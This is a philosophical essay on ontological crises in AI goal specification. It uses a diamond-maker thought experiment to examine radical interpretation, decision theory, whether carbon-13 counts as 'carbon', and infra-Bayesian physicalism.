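Frank Ramsey found a way to separate belief from desire. Suppose someone prefers a horse to a saddle, but doesn't mind whether she gets the horse on heads and the saddle on tails or the other way round. She must then think heads and tails equally likely, and Ramsey used this to measure her desires and her other beliefs. But the experimenter has to describe the gambles to her, and he assumes she understands his words as he does.

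Davidson wanted to drop this assumption. Jeffrey's theory suited him because it uses no gambles and requires only that one can combine the objects of preference with "and", "or" and "not". He therefore replaced Jeffrey's propositions with sentences the interpreter doesn't understand. The basic evidence is that the agent would rather have one sentence true than another. An interpreter could in principle observe this without knowing what either sentence means.

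### Finding the first connective

A *truth-functional connective* is a word such as "and" that forms a sentence whose truth depends only on the truth of its parts. The interpreter looks first for "not both" (the Sheffer stroke), because it is enough to define all the others.

If the unknown connective ∘ means "not both", then *s* ∘ *s* means "not *s*", and *t* ∘ (*t* ∘ *t*) is always true, since *t* and "not *t*" are never both true. In Jeffrey's theory, an always-true sentence scores 0, and this score is an average of the scores of *s* and "not *s*", so those two scores can't both be above 0 or both below it. The interpreter therefore looks for a connective where *s* and *s* ∘ *s* never both score above or both score below *t* ∘ (*t* ∘ *t*), whatever sentences *s* and *t* are.

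Suppose *s* in fact means that there is a new diamond in the vault, and *t* means that the vault has flooded. The agent gives *s* a desirability of 10 and its negation −2.5, and gives *t* −9 and its negation 1. The interpreter sees only the order, which from best to worst is

*s*,  *t* ∘ *t*,  *t* ∘ (*t* ∘ *t*),  *s* ∘ *s*,  *t*.

Five guesses about the connective fare as follows.

| If ∘ meant | *s* ∘ *s* would mean | *t* ∘ (*t* ∘ *t*) would mean | Conflict with the observed order |
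|---|---|---|---|
| not both | not *s* | something always true | None |
| and | *s* | *t* | *s* ∘ *s* would rank level with *s* |
| or | *s* | *t* | *s* ∘ *s* would rank level with *s* |
| if … then | something always true | something always true | *s* ∘ *s* would rank level with *t* ∘ *t* |
| neither … nor | not *s* | something never true | *t* ∘ (*t* ∘ *t*) would have no place in the order |

Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, points out that Davidson's conditions don't exclude "neither … nor", and adds the requirement that the agent rank *t* ∘ (*t* ∘ *t*) against at least one sentence. "Not both" is then the only truth-functional connective that meets all the conditions.

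This test was Davidson's third attempt. In 1979 he had proposed looking for "one or the other but not both", assuming that such a sentence always ranks between its two parts. The logician Stig Kanger showed him that it doesn't. Rabinowicz gives an example with three equally likely cases worth 0, 2 and 3. "The first or the second" is worth 1, and "the first or the third" is worth 1.5. Exactly one of these two sentences is true in the second and third cases, so "one or the other but not both" is worth 2.5, more than either part.

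The final test is also inconclusive, because a connective that isn't truth-functional, such as "it is improbable that both", might pass it. The interpreter also can't check whether the agent's preferences obey Jeffrey's axioms before identifying the connectives the axioms mention. Rabinowicz thinks the interpreter can deal with both difficulties by hypothesizing that the connective means "not both" and then checking whether the agent's other preferences fit the axioms. If they do, that supports the hypothesis.

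### From an ordering to meanings

The other connectives follow quickly. If the agent always ranks a sentence with "~" in front of it level with *s* ∘ *s*, then "~" means "not". Once desirabilities are available, the averaging rule gives

*P*(*s*) = 1 / (1 − *U*(*s*) / *U*(not *s*)).

This is 1 / (1 + 10/2.5) = 0.2 for the new diamond and 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1 for the flood.

Davidson relies on Bolker's theorem to get the desirabilities from the ordering, and the theorem needs an algebra that is both atomless and complete. Rabinowicz objects that no language provides one, because a language has only countably many sentences and a countable algebra can't have both properties. An approximate version of the theorem might be enough, but Rabinowicz notes that proving one would not be easy. But the missing properties matter only for proving that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist, so an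 interpreter can still assume that a speaker has such probabilities and desirabilities and see whether the assumption works.

The interpreter assigns meanings last. If the agent becomes confident of a sentence whenever the coffee is ready, and loses that confidence when it isn't, the interpreter tentatively takes the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready. For sentences further from observation, the interpreter looks at what the agent counts as evidence for them. A sentence that means "it is raining" should become more probable to the agent when it accepts one that means "there is a patter on the roof".

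This step depends on the *principle of charity*, under which an interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. The speaker's beliefs have to be right by the interpreter's standards, since he has no others. Davidson regards this assumption as a requirement of interpretation rather than as generosity, because an interpreter who found a speaker wrong about nearly everything would have no reason to think he had understood her.

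Davidson's theory bears on premise 5 of the relocation claim, that neither Jeffrey's rules nor the new physics settles what the agent's terms refer to. On Davidson's account, the agent's ordering of sentences is evidence about both preference and reference, whereas the sceptic treats them as separate subjects, so that decision theory has to get its answer about reference from elsewhere. On his view, a new reading of "carbon" also changes which beliefs and desires we should attribute to the chemists. Jeffrey's rules don't settle the reading alone, but they restrict it when we combine them with charity and the causes of the agent's preferences.

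### Lewis and Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, sets a larger problem. An imaginary investigator knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves and what has affected his senses. She must work out what he believes and desires, and what his sentences mean. Lewis isn't asking how anyone could do this in practice. He wants to know how the physical facts determine the others, and he proposes six principles:

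- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his life.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: he and his usual partners in conversation try to speak truly and expect the same of each other.
- *Generativity*: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- *Manifestation*: he is normally disposed to say what he believes.
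- *Triangle*: his attitudes are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Davidson begins with attitudes to sentences, while Lewis can begin with what Karl does, so Lewis's method could attribute a desire for diamond to an agent with no language. Lewis's version of charity is also more forgiving. Karl's evidence may have misled him, so we should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. We should interpret him as sharing roughly our way of learning from evidence and our basic values, but his other beliefs and desires may differ from ours.

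Lewis (1983) later wrote in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since only a unique being would need to be interpreted from facts about him alone. Karl is one human being among many, but a diamond maker might well be the only one of its kind, so it might have to be interpreted that way.

### Interpreting an earlier self

An agent whose theory has changed can apply these methods to itself. Suppose it kept full records before anyone knew about nuclei, and now rereads them after learning nuclear physics. It can treat "carbon" in the records as a foreign word and ask which interpretation makes the most sense of what it used to believe and do.

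In a slightly different version of the story, the records describe an odd batch of graphite. Half of its atoms were carbon-13, and tests showed it was about 4 per cent too heavy for the oxygen it used in burning. The agent could make 10 stones from it, or exchange it for an ordinary batch that would make 9. The agent noted the extra weight and made the 10 stones.

If half of the batch wasn't carbon, the stones were worth at most 5 ordinary ones. Let *c* be the probability the agent gave to the sentence "this batch is all carbon" after weighing it. Keeping the batch made sense only if

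10*c* + 5(1 − *c*) ≥ 9,

so *c* was at least 0.8. The later agent can work this out without deciding what "carbon" meant. The records also show, however, that the agent was nearly certain of the sentence "all carbon atoms weigh the same". Perhaps it thought its balance was faulty. But if it used the same balance to settle its accounts that afternoon, it more likely cared little about weight when deciding what was carbon, whatever it had written about carbon in general.

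Charity now favors different readings of "carbon" depending on whether the later agent tries to make sense of the earlier choice or the earlier belief about weight. If "carbon" covered any nucleus with six protons, the batch was carbon and the choice gained the agent a stone, but its general belief about weight was false. If "carbon" covered only carbon-12, that belief was true, but the agent gave up the equivalent of at least four stones.

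Davidson offers some guidelines for such conflicts. Agreement about laws usually matters more than agreement about particular cases, which favours the carbon-12 reading. Agreement about what anyone can observe matters more than agreement about what people infer. This arguably favours the six-proton reading, because the batch was in plain view and nobody could see an atom. He admits that such guidelines are hard to make precise.

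On Lewis's version of charity, the six-proton reading is better. Anyone with the evidence available in 1850 would have believed that all carbon atoms weigh the same, so it is not uncharitable to attribute that mistake to the agent. The later agent should then choose plan B, the larger pile of carbon-13 diamond. If the records had shown the agent discarding heavy batches, both its beliefs and its choices would have favoured carbon-12, and so plan A. We can therefore use interpretation to choose between the plans when the agent's history includes a choice about a heavy batch. In the original story the chemists never met such a batch, so their choices favour neither reading.

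### How much stays undetermined?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, indeterminacy means that there is never a single correct way to determine what people mean and believe. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that such indeterminacy would refute any theory on which the physical facts fix what people think.

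Bolker's theorem allows more than one set of probabilities to fit the same preferences. Suppose two sets fit all of someone's preferences, but one gives her first sentence a probability of 0.6 and her second 0.4, while the other reverses these numbers. If she holds true whatever she thinks more than 50 per cent likely, an interpreter who wants her to be right will try to translate the first sentence as something true when using the first set, and the second sentence when using the other. The same preferences therefore support two different translations.

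Each known way of removing the looseness brings another difficulty. Hardly anyone has the preferences about impossible acts that Savage requires, and a person's behaviour doesn't reveal the judgements of likelihood that Joyce adds. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice we could offer someone would reveal preferences between Bradley's "if … then" sentences, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer".

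In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) replies on Lewis's behalf that the theory never rested on theorems of this kind. It requires people to be only roughly rational. We assign contents to their states of mind much as we assign numbers to temperatures, to keep track of what those states do. If one set of beliefs and desires normally leads to more coffee-seeking than another, we represent it as giving more utility to worlds where the person has coffee. Elliott adds that Lewis expected everyday psychology to have no definite answer in unusual cases, since it isn't worth preparing for problems that will mostly never arise. A pile of pure carbon-13 diamond is one such case.

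A machine reading its own records avoids much of the difficulty. It may have stored its old probabilities and desirabilities separately, so that it doesn't have to recover them from its choices, and its designers could have made it obey the axioms. But it would still have to choose how to interpret "carbon".

Davidson considers the remaining indeterminacy harmless, like the choice between grams and ounces. But that choice never affects which of two stones is heavier, whereas plan A and plan B rank in opposite orders under the two readings of "carbon", even though both readings may fit the chemists' recorded preferences equally well.

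### Whose standards?

The result of charitable interpretation also depends on the interpreter. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe that three charitable people with different beliefs, desires and evidence would each interpret the same person differently. Two copies of the diamond maker, one accustomed to making cutting tools and the other to making standard weights, could read the same notebooks and interpret "carbon" differently.

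Lewis anticipates the complaint that charity relies on our own opinion of what people ought to believe and desire, and asks, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a good reply to anyone who wants interpretation without standards, but a designer may still worry that an agent whose values have drifted will read its old goal as closer to its new one than it was. Lewis allows for the interpreter and speaker having different evidence, but this doesn't help here, because he assumes that they share their basic values.

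In *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Jackman (2003) derives another version of charity from the connection between interpretation and self-interpretation, and links it to people's authority about their own minds. After a change of theory, both the agent that wrote the notebooks and the agent that now reads them could claim this authority. The designers could tell the later agent to defer to the earlier one's standards, but it would have to interpret the notebooks to learn them.

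## Is it still the same problem once it is about meaning?

Anyone who makes the relocation claim assumes that ontology identification gets no easier when it becomes a question about meaning. This isn't obvious. Scientists change their theories without first settling what all their words refer to, and most people live without a theory of reference. If people can manage their beliefs without such a theory, perhaps an agent can manage its goals without one.

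### Beliefs need translating too

Chemists who knew nothing of nuclei believed that carbon burns and wanted more diamond. An agent with the same belief and preference has to carry both over when it adopts nuclear physics, and both involve the concept of carbon. Nobody thinks the agent needs a theory of meaning to go on believing that carbon burns. A defender of propositions can argue that preferences are no different from beliefs in this respect, so the agent doesn't need one to go on wanting diamond either.

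One reply is that observation corrects mistranslated beliefs but not mistranslated goals. Suppose the agent wrongly takes the chemists' word "carbon" to refer to silicon. It then expects silicon to burn to a gas, as carbon did for the chemists. When it burns some and gets a white solid, it can tell that something is wrong. But suppose the mistake affects only its goal. The agent then makes silicon crystals and counts them as a success. It correctly predicts how they will behave, so no failed prediction reveals the mistake.

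*Why can’t we use wrong probabilities in real life?* gives a numerical example of how evidence exposes bad beliefs. The owner of a startup thinks it is 90 per cent likely to succeed, when the right figure is 10 per cent. For a single decision, the owner could still get the right expected value by also valuing success at one-ninth of what it is worth. Then the owner sees evidence that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed than if it will fail. The right probability rises from 10 to about 18 per cent, so the expected value should rise by about 80 per cent. The owner's probability rises only from 90 to about 95 per cent. It would have to rise to 164 per cent to keep the expected value right.

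An agent with the wrong utilities can still update its beliefs perfectly forever. For example, it might value a carbon-13 diamond at 10 when the chemists would have valued it at 0.

Still, this reply to the parity argument goes too far, because the agent may use the same concept of carbon in its beliefs and its goal. If it learns from burning silicon that the chemists' carbon wasn't silicon, it also learns that the carbon in its goal isn't silicon. Evidence can therefore rule out gross mistranslations of a goal, as long as the goal shares its terms with the agent's beliefs.

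The agent's predictions can't settle whether carbon-13 counts as carbon, because it makes the same predictions about every stone whichever of the chemists' conflicting beliefs about carbon it gives up. It could even stop using the word "carbon" and describe both piles in terms of protons and neutrons without losing any predictions. But it can't leave its goal undecided, because the carbon-12 reading favours plan A, the pile of ordinary diamond, and the six-proton reading favours plan B, the larger pile of carbon-13 diamond.

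The same difference appears when a term refers to nothing. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* describes alchemists who thought phlogiston caused fire. They always fitted this belief to the fire afterwards, so it gave them no predictions in advance, and they could have dropped it without changing what they expected to see. Someone whose goal was to collect phlogiston would also have lost the thing they were trying to collect.

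Other people's reactions could supply some of the missing correction. If the agent makes silicon crystals and the chemists complain, it has evidence that it misunderstood them. But the complaint gives it a reason to change its goal only if it already cares what the chemists wanted. Designers have good reason to make it care, but it then has a goal that concerns the chemists and must be able to identify them in its model of the world.

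### Keeping the word "carbon"

Another defence of propositions starts from the fact that people rarely think about what their words refer to. If someone asks what "carbon" refers to, an English speaker can answer "carbon". Philosophers call this *disquotation*, because it removes the quotation marks. An agent that still has the word "diamond" can do the same. It wants more diamond, so it asks whether carbon-13 stones are diamond and looks for reasons for or against. Premise 4 of the relocation claim, that the agent's judgement depends on what its terms refer to, may be true, but the agent can make that judgement without thinking about reference.

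This seems right, and it means the agent doesn't have to study semantics before it can act. But it doesn't settle whether carbon-13 is carbon. An agent that knows all the physics can be as unsure about that question, which is about atoms, as about whether the word "carbon" refers to carbon-13.

People seem to get by in roughly this way. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* observes that we have little idea how to translate our values into the states of a new model. It suggests that in practice we keep our old picture of the world and our old values, and add some rules for consulting the new physics in a few situations. An engineer who knows that a bridge is made of atoms still thinks about beams and cables, and turns to atomic physics only to find out why the steel has cracked.

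But the two pictures can disagree about whether two events are different. Suppose a machine scans a traveller, destroys his body and builds an exact copy in another city. If each person is a basic thing, as many people assume, it matters a great deal whether the machine has moved the traveller or killed him and made someone else. A more advanced physics might not distinguish between these cases. Someone who learned from it where every particle went would still not know whether to use the machine.

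Disquotation also works only while the word is in use. Once chemists stop using the word "phlogiston", "'phlogiston' refers to phlogiston" is no longer a sentence of their language. An agent that wanted as much phlogiston as possible could keep the word, but then every plan would score zero, because its new theory implies that there is no phlogiston. It could instead replace the word with one from the new theory, such as "hydrogen". Disquotation doesn't determine which word it should choose, so the agent would need a theory of reference.

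Words that an agent needs only to state its goal are especially likely to disappear. An agent that organizes its language for prediction has little use for "carbon" once it can count protons and neutrons. Its designers could stop it from deleting the word. But if the agent no longer uses "carbon" to reason about matter, new discoveries will have little bearing on the word, and the agent may have no opinion about whether carbon-13 is carbon.

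### Looking for diamond from the outside

Disquotation helps only someone who already has the concept. Unlike the machine itself, designers who search a trained machine for its concept of diamond have to interpret a foreign system, as Davidson's interpreter does, and they may not be able to assume that it contains anything like a sentence.

In the worst case, there is no general method for finding the concept. AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, considers every program that might predict its inputs. Designers know that such a program's outputs are predictions of the camera's signal, but they don't know what any of the intermediate steps represent. One successful program might contain a model of every atom in the room, in an unknown format. Another might simulate a vast universe where an advanced civilization evolves and has some incentive to predict the camera's next signal.

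To calculate an amount of diamond from the second program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilization, decode its inhabitants' thoughts and find their closest concept to diamond. The designers would also have to hope that the inhabitants had already worked out how much diamond the world outside the simulation contained. A rule that could do this would be no use for reading the first program's list of atoms.

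Designers could avoid such cases by restricting the agent to hypotheses in a format they understand. If every hypothesis describes objects and how they affect one another, designers can look for whatever usually causes pictures of diamonds, although this might turn out to be a person printing them rather than a diamond. They could also search for diamond's structure, by looking for objects that each contain six things of each of three kinds and bind to four similar objects. They wouldn't need to know in advance how these objects are labelled in the model, and they could repeat the search whenever the agent revised it.

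But the description used in such a search determines which isotopes count as carbon. If the three kinds of things are electrons, protons and neutrons, the search finds carbon-12 but misses carbon-13, which has seven neutrons, so the agent chooses plan A. If the designers leave out neutrons, the search finds both isotopes and the agent chooses plan B. Designers who knew nothing about neutrons couldn't have written the first description, but those who know about them still have to decide which description they want.

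When a search finds several matches, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. This is better than averaging over the matches, especially if they favour different plans. But the agent first has to identify its programmers. If its goal describes programmers as beings made of carbon atoms, and it now believes that the universe contains only quantum fields, it has the same trouble with "programmer" as with "diamond". If it asks someone else who the programmers are, it has to identify that person too.

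The regress is less serious than it sounds. The agent could identify its programmers as whichever agents caused its code to exist, a description that doesn't mention carbon. It could also rely on clear cases, since the discovery of neutrons gives nobody a reason to doubt who wrote the program. The programmers might die, or the agent might influence their answers, but those problems would remain even if everyone agreed on the meaning of "programmer".

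How hard the search is in practice depends on how closely a machine's concepts resemble ours. Wentworth and Lorell see grounds for optimism. They note that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, and infer that children have done nearly all of the search for possible referents before they hear the word. (Five yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 candidates.) Neural networks also seem to represent many concepts that people recognize. Researchers have grafted parts of one network onto another and merged networks, which suggests that different networks represent things in similar ways. Work by Huh and colleagues in 2024 also suggests this.

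Wentworth and Lorell conclude that concepts largely converge by default, but without any guarantee, so they looked for a guarantee in natural latents. On this evidence, designers have a good chance of finding something close to the ordinary concept of diamond in a modern network. The evidence is less informative about rare cases, such as stones of pure carbon-13.

### When the meaning is clear but the value isn't

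A person who stops believing in God may understand the word "God" exactly as she did before, but now think it refers to nothing. If she wanted above all to please God, a theory of reference can't help her decide how to live now, because she already knows what she wanted and believes that nobody can have it.

Jeffrey's theory can help her if she had already considered the possibility. Suppose she used to think God was 90 per cent likely to exist, whatever she did, and gave her religious practices the following values.

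| Practice | Value if God exists | Value if not | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to the poor | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 2 |
| Keeping a fast | 8 | −1 | 7.1 | −1 |

Before she loses her faith, the desirabilities are weighted averages, such as 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Afterwards, they are the figures in the third column, if we ignore the shift in the zero point. She should go on giving to the poor and will probably stop fasting. The news may be painful, but she isn't in an ontological crisis, because she already had a preference about what to do if there was no God.

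Many believers have no such numbers. Someone certain that God exists might never have asked what giving to the poor would be worth if God didn't exist. An austere algebra, which leaves out whatever the agent thinks impossible, wouldn't contain the proposition that she gives to the poor and God doesn't exist. When she loses her faith, she has to form a new preference. The averaging rule can't produce one from numbers she never had, and knowing what "God" means doesn't help.

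Sometimes the difficulty remains even though a term refers to something. A person who learns that human beings consist of atoms may feel that nothing matters any more. One explanation is that human desires evolved together with particular ways of representing things. Faces and voices prompt concern for others, but a description of molecules may not. Such a person knows what "human being" refers to, but can't bring herself to care about it when it is described as a collection of atoms.

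*Ontological Crises* (2018) objects that writers on AI usually pick examples where it seems fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The case of chimpanzees is less obvious. As long as people think of minds as indivisible, they can divide the world into persons and everything else. Once they learn that minds have parts, they find that a chimpanzee has some of them but not others. It can feel empathy and plan towards a goal, but it has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no language in which one sentence can contain another.

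People could agree on all these facts and still argue about whether a chimpanzee is a person. They are usually arguing about how much to care about chimpanzees, not about how to use a word. If a machine with the goal of protecting persons redefined "person" in terms of regions of the brain, it would settle that argument, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, raises the same issue on a smaller scale. It forms the same chemical bonds as other carbon, but it is radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Suppose the agent's goal is to maximize the total time that carbon atoms spend in diamond. It can easily allow for the decay, since a carbon-14 atom lasts about 8,200 years on average. But it also has to decide whether "carbon" covers carbon-14, and if it decides that it does, it is also deciding to value those years.

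The claim that the problem moves into the theory of meaning is therefore incomplete, because some questions that seem to be about meaning are about what to value. It might be possible to separate the two. One could ask how an agent should recognize carbon in nuclear physics if carbon-12 were the only isotope, so that there were no edge cases to argue about. A further task would be to design an agent that notices edge cases and refers them to people.

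Preferences over propositions have an advantage over utility functions here. As *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* points out, if utility is a function of the complete physical state of the universe, an agent that knew that state would have no uncertainty about utility. Any moral facts would have to follow from the physical ones. An agent with an algebra of propositions could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still assign a probability of 0.3 to the proposition that chimpanzees matter as much as people. This would give it a reason to be careful and to ask for advice. We would still need to explain what makes 0.3 a better probability than 0.6.

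### Caring about computations

Kosoy's case that propositions aren't necessary rests on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which keeps a utility function but defines it over computations instead of physical states.

A hypothesis in this theory combines beliefs about physics with beliefs about what various programs would output. The physical part can differ completely between hypotheses. One might be about atoms and another about quarks. The agent's goal depends only on which programs the universe runs and what they output. Since the set of possible programs is the same under every hypothesis, the agent never has to replace the domain of its utility function.

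*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the example of 7 × 9 to explain what it means for the universe to run a program. The universe runs this calculation if the physical facts are compatible with only one answer. If they were compatible with both 16 and 42, nothing in the physical world could depend on the answer. Nobody could have typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, for instance, or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

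An operation called the *bridge transform* uses the agent's beliefs about programs and physics to determine which programs the universe runs. Roughly, it compares what the physical world would be like if a program had different outputs. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so the chance that the universe is *not* running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp were equally likely to light in both cases, and nothing else depended on the output, the universe might not be running the program.

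An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case across the set. The theory needs a set because, with a single distribution, the bridge transform would imply that the universe runs nearly every program.

To specify a diamond maker, designers choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" is well defined and write a program that simulates that physics. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the simulation of that history. Quarks and electrons can run it without a computer by interacting in a way that carries out the chemistry in the program. The diamonds are then real, whatever they are ultimately made of. The agent therefore doesn't need to find carbon atoms in a list of quarks, which is where AIXI-atomic would have failed.

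According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, another advantage of defining goals over programs is that two agents with different senses want the same thing when their functions over those programs are the same. It is hard to say what wanting the same thing would mean for them when each defines its rewards in terms of its own actions and observations.

### The price of the theory

The original bridge transform never excludes the possibility that the universe runs additional programs, because a closer look at matter might always reveal more of them. As a result, the theory can represent only goals on which running an extra program never makes things worse, a restriction called the *monotonicity principle*. Consider an agent that cares only about the experience of a red room and the experience of a green room. However much the agent dislikes green, the principle makes a universe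 that runs neither experience the worst case and a universe that runs both the best.

It follows that a selfish agent must regard death as the worst possible outcome and can never object to extra copies of itself. The principle also implies that no world can be worse than nothing, although people can easily imagine worlds so miserable that it would be better if they didn't exist. This is acceptable for a diamond maker, which has no reason to object to extra diamonds, but not for an agent meant to prevent suffering.

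*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a *conservative* bridge transform, which treats a program as not running unless the agent's beliefs imply that it must be. This lets an agent have the goal that some program not run. However, it also lets an agent gain new possibilities by ruling out others, which should not happen. For example, if an agent has no idea how a program's output is related to the physical world, the transform leads it to conclude that there is definitely no connection. If it then becomes certain of the output, it has to conclude that the universe is running the program, which it had ruled out.

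The post describes the lack of a theory of learning as the biggest remaining hole. No one has yet proved that such an agent would learn to act well, or how much it might lose while learning. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the framework to quantum mechanics, the theory that caused trouble for de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent, but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

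Even with a finished version, designers would still have to choose the program. They could define diamond by its large-scale properties, such as hardness, or by its molecular structure. These definitions might pick out the same things in our universe but different things in others, much as "the liquid in the lakes" and "H₂O" refer to different substances on Twin Earth. The theory treats the designers' choice as a matter of definition.

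The choice of program could change which of the chemists' two plans the agent picks. If the chemists had written a program in which every carbon atom weighs 12 units, nothing in a pile of carbon-13 stones would carry out that part of the simulation, and the agent would presumably choose plan A. If they had simulated only chemical reactions, it would presumably choose plan B. A program has an advantage over the word "carbon" because it has to treat each case in a definite way. But the chemists would have included or omitted weight for other reasons, such as saving effort, without knowing that this decided whether carbon-13 counts as carbon.
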